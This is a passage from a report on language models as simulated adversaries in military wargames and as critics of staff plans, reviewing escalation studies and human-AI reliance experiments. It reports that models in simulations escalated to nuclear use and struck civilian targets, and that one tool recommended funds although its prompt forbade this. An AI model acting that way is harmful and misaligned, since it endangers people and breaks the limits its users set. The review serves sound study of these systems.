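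According to the article, the model ran hundreds of random variations within each turn, which made nine turns equivalent to about 900 ordinary ones. More variations give a better picture of what the model produces. But *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale. A hundred weighings would give a precise but wrong answer. If the model underestimates enemy missiles, it will probably do so in most of the 900 turns.

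Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes the separate experiment behind the college's advice against overly detailed prompts. For their first course of action, the officers listed every friendly action in the prompt, and the results kept favouring friendly forces. For the second, they ran two copies of the model side by side, giving one the full list and the other only the main effort and key tasks. They judged the second copy's enemy reactions and combat results far more realistic. The officers blamed the amount of detail, but a prompt full of friendly actions, with little about the enemy's, may simply have drawn the model towards friendly success.

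In one turn of that game, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies, and the model left the friendly side at 75% of its strength and the enemy at 40%. The staff thought this absurdly optimistic until they asked for the reasoning. The model had counted the full effect of the available aircraft and artillery, while the officers had unconsciously assumed that these would contribute little. When they reran the turn with the effect of both set to "marginal", the friendly side finished at 55%.

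When the inputs changed in the rerun, the result moved in the expected direction. The article presents this as proof that the model's logic was sound, but the rerun cannot show that 75% was the right figure. The staff had still found an assumption they did not know they were making. The article also recommends the model as a red team that reasons "without friendly bias". That conclusion is odd, because the detailed prompt in the experiment consistently favoured friendly forces.

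In both college experiments, the model chose the enemy's reaction and judged the result. If friendly losses are light, the staff cannot easily tell whether the enemy chose badly or the model judged the losses too low. A staff could separate the two jobs by asking the model for the enemy's move, then having an officer calculate the losses from the tables.

### Escalation in simulated crises

The enemy in those games was too mild, but many simulation studies have found the opposite fault. An early one, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Both the experts and the models played American officials during a crisis with China near Taiwan. The study therefore tested whether models behave like American experts, and it provides little evidence about whether they can behave like Chinese ones.

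The players had 21 possible actions, from diplomacy to invasion. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. The simulated teams were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon select targets. When the models wrote out the discussions within a team, the simulated players showed what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony".

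Lamparth and colleagues made some simulated players pacifists and others aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant difference in what the teams did. This is the result that matters most for playing an adversary, because a staff that asked one of these models to play a reckless militia leader might have got the same moves as if it had asked for a cautious leader. All three models are now very old, but a staff can easily repeat the check on a current one by running the game once with each kind of leader. If the moves are the same, the staff should not treat either set as showing how the real commander would act.

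In another 2024 study, five language models each controlled a country in an invented world. In a policy brief on the results, Stanford HAI reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes as far as nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained on human feedback.

More recent models have also played nuclear powers. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, describes a simulation in which two fictional states could announce one intention, act on another and remember earlier deceptions. The models produced about 760,000 words of reasoning. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, report that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The full study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), argues that such games could become a powerful way to explore crises if researchers can establish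 where models reason as people do and where they don't.

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, expected similar results when they set up their own game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. But the models resolved the crisis without war, though with some nuclear demonstrations. Giving one country, Red, more tactical nuclear weapons did not change this. The players had chosen their own aims in these games. When League and Dawson instead told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models began using nuclear weapons.

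They suspect that a game's goals cause the escalation, rather than a disposition in the model. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in that players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They do not know which difference mattered. To find out, they propose a few hundred runs of one scenario on one fixed version of a model, varying both the goals and how players enter their moves. These runs would be cheap, and it is surprising that people drew so many conclusions about warlike AI before doing them.

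Panda and Reddie put more weight on the training text. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, since deterrence depends on adversaries believing them, and voice their doubts in private meetings that are not in the training text. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the 2024 experiments, similarly suggests in The Decoder that crises that end peacefully leave less to write about. The training text and an instruction to win could both contribute, since a model might draw on the coercive strategies in its training text only when told to win.

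The Arctic game fits this reading, though it was a single game with a different model. Its prompt penalised escalation and set no clear objective, and experts found the simulated Russia too restrained. A staff may therefore be able to get a cautious or a reckless opponent from the same model by changing a few lines of the prompt. For the evacuation, the staff should have the model play the militia at least twice, once trying to survive the week and once trying to humiliate the task force, without treating either as the normal case.

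### Mirror-imaging, stereotypes and wording

The Arctic game suggests that a model is no less prone to mirror-imaging than a staff officer, even though it has not spent twenty years in one army. The model portrayed Russia as weighing gains against losses, much in the manner of a Western policy paper, while the specialists described a leadership that often cares more about avoiding humiliation than about material losses. Wolfe attributes this partly to training on a broad range of written and theoretical material, which leads models to give reasonable, consensus answers. A model could similarly portray a militia commander as calmly counting ferry sailings when the real commander is furious that government soldiers killed his brother.

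Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decision-making would not capture how weird people are. Human officers in a red cell have the same trouble portraying foreign leaders, but they can at least tell the staff which parts of their portrayal are guesswork.

Stereotypes also distort the adversary, by making it act too much like its reputation. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, the model followed the historical record and had France invade Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model playing a present-day army might likewise repeat the last war that journalists covered at length, and a staff that prepared for those moves would not be ready for what the enemy had learned since.

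The name of a country can also affect a model's answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites an evaluation, based on UN Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. It also cites a test of foreign-policy advice in which the recommendations depended on which state was acting. A staff that asks a model how Russia would respond may get the picture of Russia found in Western commentary, which is roughly the picture its officers already have.

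*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) isolates the effect of location in a simulated air conflict. In each game, one model played all six unnamed countries for fourteen turns. The scenarios were identical except that they were set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played ten games per region. Any consistent difference between regions would have to come from what the model associates with the place, although ten games can reveal only fairly large differences.

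Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes per game on civilian targets such as hospitals and residential areas, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Across all the models, the average expected number of civilian deaths per strike on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These models are out of date, so the figures are no guide to current ones. But if the enemy becomes more brutal after a staff switches models, the new model may be the only reason.

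A staff can apply Drinkall's method to its own plan. It runs the evacuation scenario again with the names removed, then a third time with the city moved to another continent. If the militia shells the port only after the move, and nobody can identify a fact about the new location that would explain it, the staff should attribute the shelling to stereotype.

The wording of a scenario can affect a model's answers as much as the names in it. Besides the goal and the menu of moves, the language of the prompt may matter. League and Dawson cite research in *Nature* which found that models prompted in the language of a country with strict press control give answers friendlier to its government. Prompting in Russian might therefore bring a model closer to how the Russian government describes itself, which could differ from how it makes decisions.

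What the staff leaves out of the prompt also shapes the opponent. The Arctic prompt gave weight to two Russian intelligence services but omitted the GRU, the military one, which runs many of Russia's cyber and covert operations. Wolfe suspects that this made the model's Russia less aggressive than it should have been. The evacuation staff could make a worse mistake without noticing if its description of the militia mentions a fear of foreign condemnation. The model would then very likely have the militia hold its fire, and the game would take for granted the assumption it was meant to test. Planners should give the model their observations of the militia without their conclusions.

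### The demand for a safety case

Riedl and Matlin (2026) argue in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis management without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it is auditable if outsiders can check it. Until such a case exists, they would use open-ended wargames only to test the models themselves.

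They worry most that the model's words determine both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. They name five ways for this to go wrong, and the games at George Mason and Leavenworth offer likely examples of several. "Adjudication opacity" is a risk whenever officers have 90 seconds to question a model's casualty figures. "Role collapse" fairly describes a model that plays Russia as if it were a cautious ministry in any country. Its failure to do anything shocking could count as a "failure of strategic imagination". The other two are "escalation-through-adjudication", where the umpire's rulings escalate the conflict, and "decision laundering", where a choice gains authority because it has been through a game.

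Riedl and Matlin also argue that ordinary benchmarks cannot establish safety in these settings. That seems right when a model plays the adversary. A benchmark can test whether a model knows the law of the sea, but there is no known correct answer for what a particular government will do in a crisis that has never happened.

A critic may be useful even if it only provokes thought. The officers at Leavenworth learned something about their use of aircraft from a casualty estimate that may have been wrong. Panda and Reddie similarly welcome models as assistants that help human players think through an adversary's likely responses, though they call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames, because wargames exist to study human judgement. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), an article by a wargaming practitioner, also accepts that AI can play "a decent Red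 cell" and leaves it to people to separate real insights from artefacts of the model.

This reply works when officers can check a move independently of the model. An engineer can inspect the bridge and report whether one checkpoint would block it, however well or badly the model understands the militia. The reply is weaker when a game reassures people. If the model's militia never shells the port, the game won't prompt officers to consider shelling, and the commander may hear that the plan survived a red team. The Arctic game could have given NATO planners the same false reassurance about Russian nuclear threats.

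As written, the rule that Riedl and Matlin propose seems too broad for a battalion staff that wants ten ideas in a morning about what the enemy might do. Few staffs could produce a safety case for that, so they would probably end up with no ideas at all. The rule is hard to fault when a headquarters wants to cite a game's outcome as evidence that a plan will work. For uses between these two, a staff could add a danger to its list because the model played it, but not remove one because the model didn't.

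### AI adversaries in officer training

Misrepresenting the adversary has smaller consequences in a classroom. Garinet and Murphy (2026) argue in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* that many exercises are too predictable. Instructors script the enemy to suit the lesson, and officers familiar with the design learn to beat the exercise instead of an opponent who adapts. Good human opponents would solve this, but they need experience, preparation and constant attention from instructors, so schools trade realism against the number of officers they can train.

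Garinet and Murphy propose using AI to vary the enemy's behaviour so that young officers face a wider range of situations. Instructors would stay in charge, and standard training would remain the foundation, since officers need to know doctrine before they can learn its limits. Schools would also need rules for using the technology, training for instructors and continuing evaluation. The aim is to improve officers' decisions, even if the software is simple.

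A classroom wargame is probably the best setting for an AI adversary. If the model cites a safety zone that a treaty doesn't contain, for example, the instructor can stop the game, point out the mistake and make it part of the lesson. The students can also argue afterwards about whether the real enemy would have done what the model did, which is good practice for questioning a plan.

The adversary might not adapt. Some of the attachés in the Arctic game found the pressure predetermined, and League and Dawson's France marched on Russia regardless of events. Students who face the same model for a year may learn its habits as thoroughly as they would a script. Worse, an enemy that fires too few missiles, like the one at Leavenworth before the officers corrected it, would teach students that weak plans succeed. A school could test for predictability by giving successive classes the same model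 and letting them talk to each other. If the later classes win mainly because the earlier ones told them what was coming, the model is as predictable as a script.

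## Experiments comparing AI critics with AI recommenders

The officers at Leavenworth read enemy moves and casualty estimates from a model, but nobody compared their decisions with those of similar officers who read a recommendation instead. Researchers outside the armed forces have compared critics with recommenders, mostly in experiments where people recruited online sorted news stories, priced houses or guessed strangers' incomes. People who saw a recommendation generally accepted more of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw only criticism or evidence used less of its good advice. Which group made better decisions depended largely on how often the AI was right.

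### How researchers measure reliance

To measure reliance, researchers use questions with known answers and separate the ones the AI got right from the ones it got wrong. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, then calculate two fractions:

- Over-reliance = wrong final decisions where the AI was wrong ÷ all decisions where the AI was wrong
- Under-reliance = wrong final decisions where the AI was right ÷ all decisions where the AI was right

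Suppose an officer makes 20 decisions with help from an AI that is right about 13 of them and wrong about 7. The officer decides wrongly in 3 of the 7 cases where the AI is wrong and 2 of the 13 where it is right. The over-reliance rate is then 3/7, or 43%, and the under-reliance rate is 2/13, or 15%.

If the AI is right in a share q of the cases, the officer's overall error rate is q × under-reliance + (1 − q) × over-reliance, which here gives 5 wrong decisions out of 20. A given rate of under-reliance therefore causes more errors as the AI improves. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, an extra percentage point of under-reliance raises the error rate nine times as much as an extra point of over-reliance.

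*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance more narrowly, counting only cases in which the person gave the same wrong answer as the AI. The definitions agree when there are two options. With three, someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer and picks a different wrong one is over-reliant by Ma's formula but not by Le's.

Neither formula shows whether the AI changed anybody's mind. An officer who independently makes the same mistake as the AI still counts as over-reliant. Ten of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) deal with this by also recording the person's first answer. They measure how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's correct answer, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

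All these measures suit choices between fixed options. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the few studies of reliance on language models have concentrated on judging whether factual statements are true. A staff can also accept half of an objection, or accept all of it and then fix the wrong part of the plan, and the measures cover neither case.

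Many studies also ask people how much they trust the AI, but their trust may not match how much they rely on it. A commander may distrust a model but follow it anyway because there is no time to check. Another may trust a model because it usually agrees with the staff, though this agreement is no evidence that the model is right. People also usually report their trust once, at the end, as a general impression, but they decide whether to rely on the AI case by case.

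Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people whether they would use an AI's verdict on each of eight claims, such as one that a windmill never repays the energy spent on building it. People who reported more trust followed the AI more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. That figure is uncertain because the paper reports negative correlations within each of its three groups, which are hard to reconcile with a positive correlation overall.

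People who trusted the AI less made more use of the evidence behind its verdicts. So if officers say they trust a critic less than a recommender, that could be a good sign, provided they respond by checking the facts.

### Cognitive forcing and evaluative AI

Cognitive forcing means arranging the work so that people have to think before they can rely on the AI. Le and colleagues list four versions: people see the AI's recommendation only if they ask for it; they make their own decision, then see the recommendation and may revise their decision; they wait 30 seconds for the recommendation; or they see the AI's explanation but never its recommendation. The brigade at Fort Polk did something similar when it built its courses of action by hand before reading the AI's questions.

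*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people received AI recommendations on request or after a delay. These people over-relied on the AI less than those who immediately saw a recommendation with an explanation, but they performed no better, perhaps because they also rejected more good advice.

Experts may be especially likely to reject good advice. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged X-ray images before seeing the AI's opinion tended to make little use of it, even though the AI was more accurate. Officers who have spent three days on a plan might likewise make little use of an AI's objections.

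Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the techniques that improved reliance, but across all the techniques they reviewed, seven studies found a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the results are weak evidence of how a trained staff would behave.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a bigger change, "evaluative AI". The user picks a hypothesis and the software supplies evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending anything. The software can also filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the user controls which to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach, "recommend and defend", and warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort, so decision-makers may prefer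 a simple recommendation.

Evaluative AI is milder than a devil's advocate because it also gives the evidence that supports the user's position. If asked about the harbour pilots in the evacuation plan, an evaluative system might report that pilots stayed at work in some earlier wars and fled in others, while a devil's advocate would mention only the wars in which they fled.

### Recommender, analyser and devil's advocate

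Ma and colleagues compared a recommender with a devil's advocate and an "analyser", which resembles evaluative AI. They had 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants chose a category, saw the AI's help and then chose again. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 80% of the time. Some participants worked with an AI that was right about 90% of the items and others with one that was right about 65%, and the researchers told them which they had.

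The recommender showed the category that the AI rated most likely and highlighted words for and against it. The analyser highlighted words for and against all three categories and marked the two most likely. The devil's advocate highlighted only words that counted against the participant's choice and marked another category to consider, even when the AI rated the participant's choice most likely.

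This critic highlighted words but could not write an argument, unlike the kind of language model a staff would use. Someone who had chosen "politics" might see a few words marked as evidence against that choice, with no explanation of why they mattered.

| | AI right on 90% of items | AI right on 65% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Recommender significantly better than both other roles | Analyser highest, but significantly better only than the devil's advocate |
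| Over-reliance | Devil's advocate lower than the analyser | Devil's advocate and analyser both lower than the recommender |
| Under-reliance | Recommender lower than both other roles | Devil's advocate highest |

The weighted average explains most of this. The better AI was right more often than the participants, so they lost more by doubting it than by following it, while the weaker AI was right less often than they were, so its recommendations were more likely to mislead them. The devil's advocate did not do well with the weaker AI either. It reduced over-reliance compared with the recommender, but it also made people doubt correct answers, including ones on which they and the AI agreed.

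Ma and colleagues conclude that the devil's advocate reduces over-reliance however accurate the AI is. With the more accurate AI, though, they report a significant reduction only compared with the analyser. That AI was wrong about only two of the 20 news stories, so all the evidence about over-reliance on it comes from those two. The six groups were also small, with about 23 people in each.

Participants were reluctant to go on using the devil's advocate, whichever AI they had. With the better AI, they also found the devil's advocate more mentally demanding than the analyser. Officers can close a program they dislike, so a commander who wants the staff to use a critic may have to make it a required step in planning.

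### Evidence without a recommendation

Le and colleagues tested the evaluative approach on house prices. They recruited 302 people online, showed them the features of 12 houses, such as age and location, and asked how likely each house was to have a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no prediction.

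Without the prediction, over-reliance fell from 73.9% to 53.3%, while under-reliance rose from 17.8% to 24.4%. People's probability estimates were also more accurate, and they took no longer. A third group saw the evidence behind the AI's prediction but not the prediction. Its over-reliance was about as low, at 54.2%, but its under-reliance was 41.3%. People in this group apparently ignored the evidence because they could not tell what it was meant to support. An objection to a plan could fail for the same reason if the assumption in dispute is not named.

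Removing the recommendation did not protect people from misleading evidence. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. Everyone chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favours any method that makes people doubt it. If the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance stayed the same with an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would be wrong about 23% of the time with the recommendation and 27% with the evidence alone. The two error rates would be equal with an AI that was right about 76% of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because some people who avoided the AI's wrong answer will have chosen the other wrong one. People might also rely more on an AI that they had seen to be accurate.

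Kornowicz found no benefit from the evaluative approach in an experiment with 375 people in Germany. Participants estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Kornowicz scored each estimate by the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

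People who saw only a recommendation scored best, at 0.173. Those who worked without AI scored 0.200, and those who could click to see evidence for and against scored worst, at 0.230. But none of these differences was statistically significant, and each person made only four estimates. The AI was right in 15 of the 20 cases from which Kornowicz drew the strangers. That is close to the accuracy at which we would expect no difference from Le's figures, but the tasks differed, so this may be a coincidence.

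Kornowicz's other results are a bigger problem for the idea that officers will keep thinking if the AI gives no answer. Only 63% of participants with the evidence buttons opened all the evidence every time. When asked afterwards how they had decided, people without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 of the strangers' characteristics, compared with 2.0 for those who saw only a recommendation and 1.6 for those with the buttons. It seems that people can let a list of arguments replace their own thinking as easily as they can a recommendation.

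### Comments on the user's own reasoning

Reicherts and colleagues built an investment tool that comes closer to critic framing, because it comments on reasons that users have written down. They compared it with a recommender in a study of 21 people, most of whom had experience with the kind of funds involved. Each participant revised an investment portfolio once with each tool. Both tools used GPT-4o.

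After reading the AI's comments, participants departed from their written plans in 23% of their trades. With the recommender, 45% of their trades came directly from its suggestions. These percentages measure different things, but they suggest participants kept more of their own plan when the AI only commented on it. The comments led to slightly better diversification across countries, while the recommendations led to slightly better diversification across sectors.

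Participants took twice as long with the commenting tool (17.5 minutes compared with 8.6) and spent nearly half of that time writing out their reasons. A military staff has to write down its reasons anyway, so the tool could add less time there.

Before seeing how their portfolios performed, 86% of participants felt confident in the decision they had made with the recommender, and 67% in the one made with the commenting tool. Afterward, 43% were satisfied with the recommender decision and 67% with the commenting-tool decision. Reported trust was almost the same, at 71% for the recommender and 76% for the commenting tool. The study had only 21 participants, and the researchers did not test whether any of these differences could be due to chance.

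During development, the commenting tool occasionally recommended particular funds, although its prompt forbade this. A model told to criticise a staff's plan without proposing one may therefore sometimes propose one anyway, and an unrequested suggestion can anchor the staff as much as one they asked for.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in AI-written plans and drafts. They spotted errors better when prompts made them examine the plan's assumptions than when prompts asked "what if". This was the only significant difference in accuracy between the techniques. One significant result among several comparisons is weak evidence, but it gives some support to checking assumptions before imagining how events might go wrong.

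### Written counterarguments and explanations

An objection written by a language model can be much more persuasive than a few highlighted words. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan about two moral dilemmas. In one, pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge. Each participant answered, then read aloud a GPT-4o argument for the opposite view.

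About 32% of participants reversed their judgement in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma. These rates are high for a single prewritten argument that participants could not discuss. General trust in AI did not predict who changed their mind, which is another reason not to treat a trust questionnaire as a measure of reliance. Participants who had found the question difficult were more likely to reverse their answer. Lower confidence also predicted reversal, but only in the switch dilemma.

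The dilemmas have no correct answers, so the experiment shows how often an objection can change people's minds but not whether it improves their judgement. The researchers also did not test the same arguments from a human, so the effect may have little to do with AI.

None of these experiments tested a military staff or plan. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to an army study, because its lead author works at the US Army's research laboratory. Its participants were 320 members of the public, recruited online, who predicted whether students would pass a class or whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a GPT-4o prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

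People followed the AI more when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but they were no more accurate. A further analysis suggested that much of the increase came when the AI was wrong. This happened even though participants learned after every answer whether it was correct. A military staff seldom gets that feedback until the operation is under way. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down without making them more accurate.

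Explanations sometimes help a great deal. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI set up to be right on 60% of them. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%. People who also saw an explanation by ChatGPT-5 scored 72.5%, better than the AI's own 60%. They agreed with more of its correct answers (89% compared with 63%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (48% compared with 28%). Reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

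The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles. In one test, 27 people were right 37% of the time on their own and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. An explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

A likely reason for the difference is that people can check the explanation of a logic question against the text, step by step, whereas an explanation of why a student will probably fail gives them nothing to check. If this is right, an objection to a staff plan should be most useful when it points to a sentence in an annex or a sum in the ferry timetable. But the LSAT experiment tested an AI that made recommendations and gave its reasons, not a critic, and each group had only 20 people.

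### How good a critic has to be

A short calculation shows when an AI that always objects will improve people's decisions. Assume that there are two options, one right and one wrong, and that people choose correctly with probability p before they hear the objection. The critic then gets them to abandon a share a of their wrong choices and a share b of their right ones. With only two options, abandoning a wrong choice always means taking the right one. Accuracy therefore changes by:

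(1 − p)a − pb

The critic helps only if this is above zero, which means that b must be smaller than a(1 − p)/p.

Suppose officers make 100 such choices and get 80 of them right, so p is 0.8. The critic talks them out of half of their 20 mistakes (a = 0.5), which adds 10 right choices. If it also talks them out of more than 10 of their 80 right choices, they end up worse off than before. The critic therefore helps only if b is below 0.125. The better the officers are to start with, the harder this becomes:

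| Right before the objection | Largest share of right choices the critic can overturn without doing harm, if it corrects half the wrong ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |

In Tamura's experiment, about a third of people changed their answer. If a critic led officers to change their choices at that rate whether they were right or wrong, 80 right choices out of 100 would fall to 60. Marusich and colleagues found that people were more often right when they felt more confident, and some of Tamura's results suggest that less confident people are easier to persuade. Officers should therefore change wrong choices more often than right ones, but at 80% accuracy, the rate for wrong choices must be more than four times as high for the critic to improve accuracy.

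A critic does much better if it objects only when it disagrees. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, including on the questions that officers get wrong. It would object to 18 of their 20 mistakes and to 8 of their 80 right choices. If officers accepted half of the objections of each kind, they would finish with 85 right choices. If they corrected half of the challenged mistakes but abandoned all 8 of the challenged right choices, they would still finish with 81. This is the strongest argument for letting a critic report that it has found no serious problem. The calculation is optimistic because an AI is likely to have difficulty with some of the same questions as people.

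The same approach is riskier with an AI that is right 65% of the time, because it would challenge 13 of the mistakes and 28 of the right choices. If officers corrected half of the challenged mistakes but gave way on more than about 23% of the challenged right choices, they would end up with more mistakes than they would have made without the AI.

In planning, unlike in these two-option choices, rejecting a bad idea does not guarantee a good one, since an officer who gives up on the port may choose a worse beach. But an officer can phone the harbour master before changing the plan, while participants in most of these experiments could not check anything beyond the material on the screen. A staff that checks objections should abandon far fewer sound decisions, though checking takes longer if many of the objections are false.

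### What changes with stronger models

When there are two options, an AI that objects only when it disagrees is recommending the other option, even if its prompt calls it a critic. The difference between a critic and a recommender matters more for a plan, because an objection can leave many possible solutions open. However, a critic of a plan can also withhold a good solution from the staff.

Suppose an annex to the evacuation order mentions a large, empty passenger ship anchored off the coast. A strong model might work out that the ferries could unload there and return in four hours instead of twelve, tripling the number of sailings. But the evacuation prompt tells it not to propose another plan, so the officers learn only that their timetable has no spare sailing, and they may not think of using the ship.

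Most of these experiments used GPT-4o or much simpler software, and Cohen and colleagues deliberately gave people an AI that was wrong on 40% of the questions. Models have since improved a great deal. Where a model is now right more often than the staff, the experiments favour a recommendation over a critique, as they did with Ma's better AI. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who had help from a language model scored lower than the models did alone, so keeping the decision with a person can reduce accuracy.

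Recommendations still have a drawback, which *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) documents in five experiments. People with access to AI advice almost stopped answering "I don't know", even though the advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, they became more confident and less accurate. When rewarded for accuracy, they sought less advice and answered more accurately, but still said "I don't know" too rarely. In staff work, an officer who would have rated the assumption about the pilots as unsupported might instead accept the model's answer and ask no further questions.

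Offering two recommendations instead of one does not solve this. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had got right but did not rise significantly on those it had got wrong.

A staff could instead combine the roles by writing its own plan, answering the critic's objections and only then asking the model, in a new session, which plan it would choose. The passenger ship would then come up only after the officers had done their own thinking. They might dismiss it, as the radiologists dismissed their AI's opinion, so the commander could require a written reason for rejecting it. The critic could also attack the model's proposal. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which people over-relied less on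 an AI's prediction when they saw reasons it might be wrong than when they saw only reasons in its favour.

The better the model is at planning, the more weight its final recommendation deserves, but its planning ability is harder to establish than its accuracy on news stories. *MA-Bench* had no human staff for comparison, so it cannot settle the question. A headquarters could get a rough idea by giving its model plans from past exercises and having experienced planners compare the model's proposals with what the staff did, without knowing which came from the model.

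## Experiments with AI devil's advocates in groups

The people in those experiments decided alone, but a staff decides in a group whose members differ in rank. Groups may be more prone to over-reliance. In a 2023 experiment by Chiang and colleagues, groups followed an AI's recommendations more than individuals did, including the wrong ones. The researchers suspect that some members anchor on the recommendation and others go along to avoid friction. A devil's advocate might counter this, and several research teams have put a language model in that role.

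### Attacking the AI's advice or the group's opinion

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues had 350 people, recruited online, predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They worked in 120 groups, most with three members, and each group judged eight defendants. Members read a defendant's profile and made a prediction alone. They then saw the prediction of an AI adviser called RiskComp, discussed the case in a text chat and predicted again. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision.

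RiskComp was a simple statistical model that the researchers deliberately made flawed by training it without any Black defendants who had fewer than ten earlier adult offences. In the experiment, such defendants made up a quarter of the cases, and RiskComp was right about 37.5% of the time on them and 62.5% of the time on the others. Participants had watched it get 75% of the practice cases right, but those cases included no one from the excluded group, so participants had reason to trust it more than its later accuracy justified. A staff could make the same mistake with a model that did well in exercises and was then used in an unfamiliar kind of war.

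The devil's advocate was a separate program, GPT-3.5, in four versions. Two attacked RiskComp's prediction, and two attacked the group's initial majority prediction. For each target, one version only posted three short criticisms at the start, while the other took part in the chat. The interactive version checked every message and, when one both analysed the case and supported the position under attack, wrote a sentence or two questioning the person's reasoning. A fifth set of groups had no devil's advocate.

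Only the interactive critic of RiskComp raised accuracy significantly, by 0.135 standard deviations of all the groups' results on the same case (p = 0.047). A group is either right or wrong about a case, so the standard deviation is at most about 0.5, and the improvement was at most about 7 percentage points, or roughly half an extra correct decision per group. The evidence for it is also thin, because the researchers compared four critics with no critic, and the usual correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125.

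The critic did not clearly do what it was designed for. None of the four versions significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp's wrong advice, and most of the gain in accuracy came from ordinary defendants, not from the kind RiskComp had not been trained on. Chiang and colleagues point out that the critic was given RiskComp's predictions but no information about its training. With that information, it might have warned groups about the cases where the advice was worst. A staff that uses one model to check another should therefore tell the critic about the first model's known weaknesses.

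The two versions that attacked the majority are closer to the proposal for military staffs, because they challenged the participants' own opinions. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 argued too weakly to change a majority's mind, or that the criticism made people less confident and less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive critic attacked the majority than when it attacked RiskComp. People may also find it easier to drop a program's opinion than one they have already stated.

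Only 17 groups had an interactive critic that challenged the majority, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Current models also argue far better than GPT-3.5, which it used. The experiment's one positive result supports using a critic to check an AI's recommendation, but provides hardly any support for using one to check a plan that people wrote.

### Better decisions, lower self-ratings

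Members of groups with the interactive critic of RiskComp made the most accurate decisions but rated their own performance lowest. They gave themselves 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.42 in groups that got only the three opening criticisms of RiskComp. They rated the usefulness of what their teammates told them at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups without a critic. Their discussions were about 200 words longer. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant arguing caused some discomfort or discord.

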